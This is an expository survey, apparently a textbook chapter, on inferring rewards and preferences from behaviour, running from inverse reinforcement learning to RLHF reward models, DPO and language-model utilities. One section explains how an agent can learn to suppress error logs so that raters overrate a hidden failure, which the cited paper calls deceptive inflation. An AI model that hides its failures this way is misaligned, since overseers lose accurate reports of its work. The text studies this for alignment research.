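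| | Original payoffs | Alternative payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Buying a membership | −1 | −0.33 |
| Exercising | −16 | −1 |
| Enjoying the benefits | 30 | 0 |
| Value at the start of buying and exercising | 1 | −0.83 |

Both agents buy a membership 39% of the time and, once they have it, exercise 27% of the time. But the first agent's best plan is to buy and exercise, while the second's is to go home straight away. An agent's choices at the gym reveal the exercise payoff plus half of the later benefit. The plan's value at the start depends on a different mixture, half of the exercise payoff plus a third of the benefit. With exponential discounting, the agent would weigh the two in the same proportion at both times, so its behaviour would determine the plan's value.

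Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is general. When agents do not discount exponentially, inverse reinforcement learning usually cannot infer enough about the payoff to find the optimal policy. This is worse than the ambiguity in earlier sections, where all the payoff functions that fitted a softmax agent agreed on the best policy in the same environment. Observing new kinds of choice would help. For example, only the agent with the original payoffs would value a contract, offered at the start, that forced it to exercise.

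### Planners and payoffs

Beliefs and discounting are parts of a larger unknown, the process that turns payoffs into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this process a planner and define it as a function that takes a payoff function and returns a policy. The planner therefore includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. The observer knows the policy and wants to infer the planner and payoff function that produced it.

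Without assumptions about the planner, any payoff function fits any policy, since the planner might return that policy whatever the payoffs are. In the two rooms, the exactly optimal agent stays in A and moves from B, but any of the following could produce the same behaviour.

| Planner | Payoff function |
|---|---|
| Maximises the total payoff | 2 for staying in A |
| Minimises the total payoff | −2 for staying in A |
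| Stays in A and moves from B, whatever the payoffs | Any |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate payoff | 1 for staying in A or moving from B |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate payoff | −1 for staying in A or moving from B |

The second row is the most troubling because an agent that minimises the negative of a payoff function behaves exactly like one that maximises the function itself, in every environment. The experiments that separate observationally equivalent payoff functions for a known planner therefore cannot tell these two agents apart. The softmax model has the same symmetry, because reversing the signs of both the payoffs and the noise scale λ leaves every choice frequency unchanged. Researchers exclude this case by assuming that λ is positive.

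This ambiguity could lead an assistant to serve someone badly when acting on their behalf. Suppose the person's payoff function is either R or −R. Whatever the assistant does, its shortfall from the best possible total under R and its shortfall under −R add up to the gap between the best and worst totals, so at least one shortfall must be half the gap or more. Armstrong and Mindermann take the general form of this result from Everitt and colleagues (2017).

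### Whether simplicity can choose

When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists often choose the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this rule doesn't work here. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an object.

1. Any planner and payoff function that fit the policy also describe the policy, because applying the planner to the payoffs produces it. No pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
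2. The last three pairs in the table need only the policy and a few extra lines of program, such as "take the action with the highest immediate payoff". They are therefore about as simple as any pair can be.
3. The pair that people would consider reasonable is more complex, because it contains information that the policy does not.

Reversing the planner and the sign of the payoffs takes only a short instruction, so the reversed pair is about as simple as the reasonable one.

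Armstrong and Mindermann prove the second step and the result about the sign for any programming language in which these basic operations are short. They only conjecture the third step. They argue that a full account of human bias would need many numbers. For example, seeing an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They also argue that any particular account contains arbitrary decisions, because people disagree about which choices are rational, both between cultures and with themselves on different occasions. They also note that thousands of years of thought about rationality have not produced a simple method.

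The reasonable pair is therefore complex, but so is human behaviour. If people have something like goals and a method of pursuing them, the shortest description of their behaviour may start by describing the goals and the method. The reasonable pair would then be about as simple as the degenerate ones, and Occam's razor would give no reason to choose it or to reject it.

Pairs that are "about as simple" as each other can still differ greatly in probability. When simplicity serves as a prior, each extra bit of program usually halves a hypothesis's probability, so a difference of only 10 bits makes one pair about 1,000 times as probable as another. The reversed pair might be that much less probable. But the size and even the direction of such small differences depend on the programming language, and nobody has a principled way to choose one. In a language designed by control engineers, who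 state objectives as quantities to minimise, the reversed description might be shorter.

This last example suggests a different reply, that the choice between R with a maximiser and −R with a minimiser is a matter of convention if the aim is only to describe behaviour. A control engineer who says that an agent minimises a cost doesn't mean that it acts against its own interests. The choice is substantive only if "payoff" means something more, such as what is good for the agent or what an assistant should pursue on its behalf. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this is the issue, and compare their result to David Hume's argument that no description of what is the case implies what ought to be.

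### Assumptions that restrict the planner

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need "normative assumptions", which they cannot get from observing behaviour. They note that people constantly judge one another's aims and mistakes, and often agree, so people must already share such assumptions. Even the weak assumption that people achieve their own aims better than they would by acting at random rules out the reversed pair.

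A stronger approach is to list specific biases. Evans and colleagues (2015) inferred people's preferences together with biases such as hyperbolic discounting and short planning horizons. When only a few models of how people plan are considered, behaviour can provide information about both preferences and biases. For example, if someone buys a gym membership every January and never goes, a known bias explains this more easily than a preference for paying for an unused membership. The method's accuracy depends on whether the list includes the biases people actually have.

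Another approach is to observe one person across many tasks. A planner that ignores payoffs needs a separate policy for each task, while a single planner that uses them can work for all. This favours planners that respond to payoffs, but it does not determine the sign of the payoffs, because the reversed planner with reversed payoffs also works in every task. To determine the sign, the observer needs some tasks with known payoffs, such as games played to win, and can learn the planner from those. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report that Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the planner from data and met significant practical difficulties. The approach also assumes that people make the same kinds of mistakes in other tasks as in those with known payoffs.

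Observers can also use evidence other than choices, such as what people say they want or whether they later express regret. But speech is also behaviour, and a planner could produce misleading speech as easily as misleading choices. To learn from speech, the observer must assume that people mostly mean what they say. This is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, but most people would find it easier to accept than a detailed theory of bias.

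### When the assumed model is wrong

No model of human behaviour will be exactly right, so it matters which modelling errors still allow a sound inference. Skalse and Abate's 2024 paper gives necessary and sufficient conditions for this under each of the standard models. The example of the two rooms shows why some errors are much worse than others.

A wrong assumption about the noise in an agent's choices can be fairly harmless. Suppose the agent with a payoff of 2 for staying in A takes the best action 90% of the time in each room, however much is at stake. The observer wrongly assumes the model from Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, in which the most frequent action is always optimal. The inferred payoffs still have the right optimal policy, as they do whenever the agent's most frequent action is the best one.

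The inferred payoffs are still wrong. With λ = 1 and a payoff of zero for moving, the observer infers 1.46 for staying in A and −1.46 for staying in B. Paying the agent any amount above 1 for each step it stays in B would make staying there its best action. If someone offered 1.5, the observer would wrongly predict that the agent still prefers to leave, because the threshold under the inferred payoffs is 2.2.

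An error in the discount factor can distort the inferred payoffs by any amount. Suppose the true γ is 0.5 and the observer assumes 0.49. For the real agent, shaping terms built with 0.49 leave an extra payoff of −0.01 × E[Φ(s')]. If Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = −1,000, this is a bonus of 10 for going to B. Some payoff functions that fit perfectly at 0.49 would therefore make an agent with the true discount factor abandon A. A correct anchor prevents this by limiting the error. If the observer fixes the payoff for moving at its true value of zero, the inferred payoffs are off by only about 0.01.

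A wrong transition rule has the same effect, because it also changes the expected value of Φ at the next step. An observer makes this error if they misunderstand the environment, or if they understand it correctly but the agent does not. Viano and colleagues (2021) developed a method meant to be more robust to such errors.

The observer may also be wrong about which actions were available. Freedman and colleagues (2020) showed that this can be catastrophic. If a café has run out of coffee, a customer who takes tea reveals nothing about which they prefer, but an observer who doesn't know about the shortage will count every cup as evidence that customers prefer tea. More data will make this observer more confident without improving the inference. Chan and colleagues (2021) tested many models of human bias and found that wrong ones can cause large errors in the inferred payoffs, but that the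 errors shrink as the model gets closer to the truth.

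## Rewards inferred from human comparisons and from language models

Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer to every question, so chatbot developers infer one from people's choices. A rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The developers use many such choices to fit a reward model, a neural network that scores each answer, and then train the chatbot to write answers with high scores. In this method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, the rater is the agent whose payoffs the developers infer.

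### Scores from comparisons

The standard reward model, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, relies on the Bradley–Terry model of choice. If r(x,y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, a rater prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability

1 / (1 + exp(r(x,y₂) − r(x,y₁))).

This is the softmax formula for two options with a noise scale of 1. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

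The formula contains only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so adding any function c(x) of the prompt to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states this as a proposition. Suppose one prompt asks for a recipe and another for a poem. The two reward models below differ by 5 in every score for the poem prompt.

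| Prompt | Answer | First model's score | Second model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | clear | 3 | 3 |
| Recipe | vague | 1 | 1 |
| Poem | lively | 0 | 5 |
| Poem | dull | −1 | 4 |

Both models predict that raters choose the clear recipe 88% of the time and the lively poem 73% of the time, so more comparisons of this kind cannot show which model is right. Having raters compare a recipe with a poem could, but it is hard to say what that comparison would mean.

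### When the offset matters

The offset is harmless if the developers only want the best answer to each prompt. The user chooses the prompt, so a chatbot that writes a single answer can't influence it, just as with the weather in the two rooms. In a longer conversation, the chatbot's answers influence what the user asks next. A chatbot trained to maximise the total score over the conversation could then gain from an offset, and the second model would reward it for steering users from recipes towards poems.

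The offset also matters when developers compare scores across prompts, for example to select good answers as training data. If they keep the two highest-scoring of the four answers, they keep both recipes using the first model and both poems using the second. If they keep every answer that scores at least 2, they keep one using the first model and three using the second.

Combining several reward models can cause the same problem within a single prompt. Offsets don't change how a weighted sum ranks the answers, because they add up to another function of the prompt, but they can change the ranking if we take the lower of two scores. Suppose one answer scores 3 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, and another scores 2 for both. The second has the higher minimum. Adding 5 to both safety scores changes the minimums to 3 and 2, so the first answer now ranks higher.

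### Direct Preference Optimization

In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues used the cancellation to train a chatbot without a separate reward model. They started from the usual training goal, which is to maximise the reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, usually the chatbot before this stage of training. The penalty is λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The best policy is

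π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/λ) / Z(x), where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one.

Solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = λ log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + λ log Z(x).

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula. Developers can therefore replace r with the first term and fit the policy directly to the raters' choices. This method is called Direct Preference Optimization.

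Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt. Equivalent reward functions predict the same choices and lead to the same best policy. If the reference policy gives every answer a positive probability, each class of equivalent functions contains exactly one of the form λ log(π/π_ref). If the reference policy is uniform, this function equals the log-policy solution up to a constant for each prompt.

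Choosing this member of the class is a convention and gives no information about how answers to different prompts compare. In the example, if λ = 1 and the reference policy gives both answers to each prompt equal probability, the scores are 0.57 and −1.43 for the recipes and 0.38 and −0.62 for the poems. Keeping the two highest-scoring answers would now select one answer to each prompt, which is a third selection from the same human choices.

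### Offsets in real reward models

*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) measured how much the offsets in six published reward models matter for selecting data. It used 378 prompts, each with four answers that people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Selecting the 30% of answers that each model scored highest gave average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection.

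The researchers then estimated each prompt's offset by averaging the scores of twelve other answers to it, and subtracted that offset from the scores. The ranking of answers to each prompt stayed the same, but the average rating of the selected answers fell by 0.07 to 0.33. The original offsets therefore contained useful information about quality.

This is surprising for the three models trained on comparisons, because comparisons do not constrain the offset. These models lost 0.15 to 0.33 points, more than most of the models trained on ratings. One possible reason is that a single network scores the answers to every prompt, so what it learns about good answers to one prompt carries over to others. The comparisons do not guarantee this, and another network that fits them equally well could have misleading offsets.

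Ratings do constrain the offset. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained reward models on rated answers to 5,239 prompts. One version learned both the differences between answers to a prompt and the prompt's average rating, while another learned only the differences. On new prompts, the 1.7-billion-parameter model that had learned the averages selected answers rated 0.12 points higher than those selected by the model that had not. But it was slightly worse at ranking answers to the same prompt, with an accuracy of 75.3% against 76.1%. The usual benchmarks test ranking within prompts, so they would have given a higher score to the model that selected lower-rated answers.

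Ratings identify the offset only if a 3 means the same for a recipe as for a poem. In a preliminary test, a chatbot trained on data selected with the original offsets was not detectably better than one trained on data selected with the adjusted offsets.

Removing offsets can still make sense for other purposes. According to Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, Wang and colleagues (2025) learn an offset for each prompt template and subtract it before training the chatbot's policy. The subtraction does not change which answer to each prompt is best.

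### Raters who see only part of what happened

Raters often judge AI agents that edit files or search the web, and may see only a log or a final report. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what such raters' choices reveal. In its model, a rater who sees an observation o believes with probability B(h|o) that the history h is what happened. The rater chooses between two observations by comparing their expected total payoffs under this belief, with softmax noise.

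If raters see everything, their choices determine the total payoff G(h) of every possible history up to a constant. This is enough to find the best policy. If they see only part, their choices determine only the averages

Σ B(h|o) G(h), where the sum runs over the histories h.

Any change to G that leaves all these averages the same is undetectable. If B is written as a matrix, these changes form its kernel. Lang and colleagues prove that the remaining ambiguity consists of the changes in this kernel that some payoff function over states could produce, plus the usual constant. Unlike potential shaping, these changes can alter which policy is best.

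In their simplest example, an agent has three actions, a, b and c, and the rater cannot tell a from c. Suppose the true payoffs are 0 for a, 1 for b and 4 for c, and the rater thinks a and c are equally likely whenever the observation is ambiguous. The rater's choices then reveal only that a and c average 1 more than b. Payoffs of 4 for a, 1 for b and 0 for c fit equally well, so the worst action can be mistaken for the best. Lang and colleagues prove that this can happen whatever the true payoffs are, as long as the rater considers both a and c possible.

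### An agent that hides its errors

In a second example, an agent installs graphics drivers and then, if it chooses, a software package called CUDA. Installing the drivers adds 1 to the reward, a successful CUDA installation adds 10 more, and a failed one subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages, which subtracts a further 1 if the installation fails. Raters see only the log. If the log shows only the drivers, the agent may have stopped there or may have hidden a failed CUDA installation.

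Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time, and raters who see such a log think there is a 50% chance of a hidden failure.

| After installing the drivers, the agent | True average payoff | Average payoff as raters judge it |
|---|---|---|
| stops | 1 | −2 |
| installs CUDA with normal logging | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| installs CUDA and suppresses errors | 3 | 4.5 |

A developer who assumes that raters see everything will train the agent to suppress errors. Raters judge an open failure at its true value of −4, but they judge a hidden failure at −2 because they consider it equally likely that the agent stopped (worth 1) or hid a failure (worth −5). Suppressing errors lowers the agent's rating only when raters put the chance of a hidden failure above 5/6.

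Raters can also be too suspicious. If CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, the best policy is to stop, which is worth 1. But raters who put the chance of a hidden failure at 90% value stopping at −4.4. The agent then learns to attempt the installation openly, which is worth −2.5, to show that it is hiding nothing. Lang and colleagues call this problem overjustification and the earlier one deceptive inflation. They prove that if what raters see depends only on what happened, any policy this kind of training produces that is not truly optimal must show at least one of the two problems.

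Lang and colleagues also trained agents with a method that took the raters' beliefs into account. It found the best policy in three of four simulated cases where standard training had failed. Two of the four cases used a different software package. The method failed in the case shown in the table because a successful installation looks the same to raters whether or not the agent suppressed errors. If raters think both kinds of success are equally likely, a payoff of 10 for each fits their choices no better than 0 for a success without errors suppressed and 20 for a success with errors suppressed. Under the second set of payoffs, suppressing errors would be worth 8 and normal logging −1.5. Some ambiguity also remained in one of the three successful cases, and Lang and colleagues attributed that success to luck.

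### Modelling what raters believe

People rarely assign probabilities to every possible history. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) instead assume that raters judge an outcome by a few features, such as whether a program is valid, simple and secure, and that the developer knows how strongly the rater believes each feature is present. The ambiguity disappears if the feature combinations raters believe they see are varied enough to build every combination that can really occur.

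In one example, a rater judges four programs and misses a security flaw in one of them. The rater believes none of the programs has a flaw, so the feedback contains no information about how much the rater minds flaws, and even a payoff function that rewards flaws fits it perfectly. If the rater also judges a fifth program and notices its flaw, the feedback determines all the payoffs. This works even though the rater still misses the first flaw, because the developer knows the rater missed it.

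The last assumption is demanding, because a developer who already knew about every flaw the rater missed would hardly need the rater's help to find flaws. Lang and Forré show that a less exact model of the rater's beliefs can suffice if it is flexible enough to include the true one and still leaves no ambiguity. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model, but have not tested this.

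Raters' beliefs about what the agent will do next can also affect their preferences. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) considers a rater who prefers the start of a route because they expect the agent to finish it well. If the agent is less capable than they think, training on this preference can make it perform worse. The paper also reports an experiment in which changing participants' beliefs about an agent's abilities changed their preferences. *RLHS* (2025) proposes collecting feedback after the rater has seen the outcome, so that they have less to guess.

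### A language model as the agent

An observer can also treat the language model as the agent and try to infer its payoffs from the text it produces. The model produces one token, which is a word or part of a word, at a time. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition rule adds the token to the text. Because the model gives every possible next token a positive probability, it behaves exactly like a softmax agent with λ = 1 and the payoff log π(token | text so far), by the log-policy solution. As with the person who rolled a die in the two rooms, this perfect fit is not evidence that the model has goals.

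The other payoff functions that fit differ from this one by potential shaping, and the potential v can be any function of the text so far. Suppose a model describes a film in one or two words. The last column uses v = 5 for the text "not" and v = 0 for any other text, without discounting.

| Text so far | Next token | Probability | Log-policy payoff | Shaped payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | good | 80% | −0.22 | −0.22 |
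| none | not | 20% | −1.61 | −6.61 |
| not | bad | 90% | −0.11 | 4.89 |
| not | good | 10% | −2.30 | 2.70 |

Under both payoff functions, the total is about −1.7 for "not bad" and about −3.9 for "not good". The model's text therefore does not determine how each total divides between the two words. If nothing after the end of the text matters, the total payoff of a complete answer is the logarithm of its probability plus a number that depends only on the prompt. So for whole answers, a language model's text leaves the same ambiguity as raters' comparisons.

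### Recovering a training reward

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, tried to infer the reward that had shaped a model's behaviour. They trained language models with up to 8 billion parameters to continue prompts without toxic language, using a toxicity classifier to provide the reward. For each prompt, they paired a continuation by the trained model with one by the original model, then fitted the Bradley–Terry formula as though a rater had preferred the trained model's continuation. They assumed the reward was a weighted sum of features of the continuation alone, and estimated the weights by Bayesian updating.

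The inferred reward separated toxic from non-toxic text well. Their average scores were 1.3 standard deviations apart for a model with 1 billion parameters and 1.8 for the largest model. When the researchers trained the original model on the inferred reward, its toxicity fell about as much as when they used the true reward. A reward inferred from only the first fifth of the data did worse and led to repetitive text that broke off abruptly.

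The method is closely related to Direct Preference Optimization. If one answer comes from the trained policy π and the other from the original policy π₀, the log odds that y₁ is the trained model's answer are

log( π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x) ) − log( π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x) ).

The fitted reward therefore estimates log(π/π₀), as far as its assumed form allows, and so describes what the training changed. If both models flattered users equally, the inferred reward would not reveal it.

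The finding that the inferred reward can replace the toxicity classifier in similar training still holds despite the ambiguity, because a prompt offset would not affect that use. However, the ambiguity defeats the broader aim of verifying what a language model is trying to achieve. Bou and colleagues' probability distribution over rewards narrowed with each round of data, which they interpret as reduced non-identifiability. But their assumption that the reward depends only on the continuation had already ruled out prompt offsets. The narrowing shows that the estimates became more precise under that assumption, but it cannot test the assumption.

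### Utilities from forced choices

Other researchers ask language models directly what they prefer. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, presented 23 models with pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They asked which state of the world the model would prefer, and put each pair in both orders. They then assumed that the utility of each outcome varies around a mean μ with variance σ², following a normal distribution. The probability of choosing x over y then depends only on

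(μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)).

The choices therefore leave a constant and a common scale undetermined.

Larger models gave more consistent answers. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the average utility of its prizes. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. None of these results depends on the constant or scale that choices leave undetermined.

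The same is true of the paper's best-known finding, that the choices of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, implied trading about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a utility curve to the number of lives for each country and looked for numbers with equal utility, so a constant or scale common to both curves cancels. But the finding shares another weakness with bets on rain. The question was about the state of the world that each description implied, so an answer may also reflect beliefs about what else is true in that world. For example, news that many people in a country survived may suggest that there was a disaster.

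The results on patience also assume that utility is proportional to money. Mazeika and colleagues offered models $1,000 now or a larger amount later, and concluded that GPT-4o discounts hyperbolically. If a model is indifferent between $1,000 now and $4,000 in a year, their calculation gives utility in a year 1/4 the weight of utility now. If utility grew with the square root of money, the weight would be 1/2.

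### Whether the utilities predict other behaviour

Mazeika and colleagues also conclude that language models have value systems that may guide their actions. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether such utilities motivate a model to do better work. They fitted utilities to seven newer models' choices, again between pairs of outcomes, and the utilities correctly predicted 94% of the choices held back from the fitting.

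The models then wrote essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical incidents. According to the prompt, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won a competition. In one version of the prompt, the outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three language models, given no information about the outcomes, judged which of the two entries was better.

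| Comparison | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| High-utility against low-utility outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort against none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect. The appeals for effort succeeded, which shows that the models could do better work and that the judges could recognise it.

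Using the utilities to predict effort assumes that they apply beyond the choices they were fitted to. Zhou and Ackerman's experiment is evidence against that assumption for writing tasks. The utilities could still guide other behaviour, such as how an agent acts when it controls real resources. The models may also have treated the promised funding as fictional, although the harmful outcomes did make their work worse.
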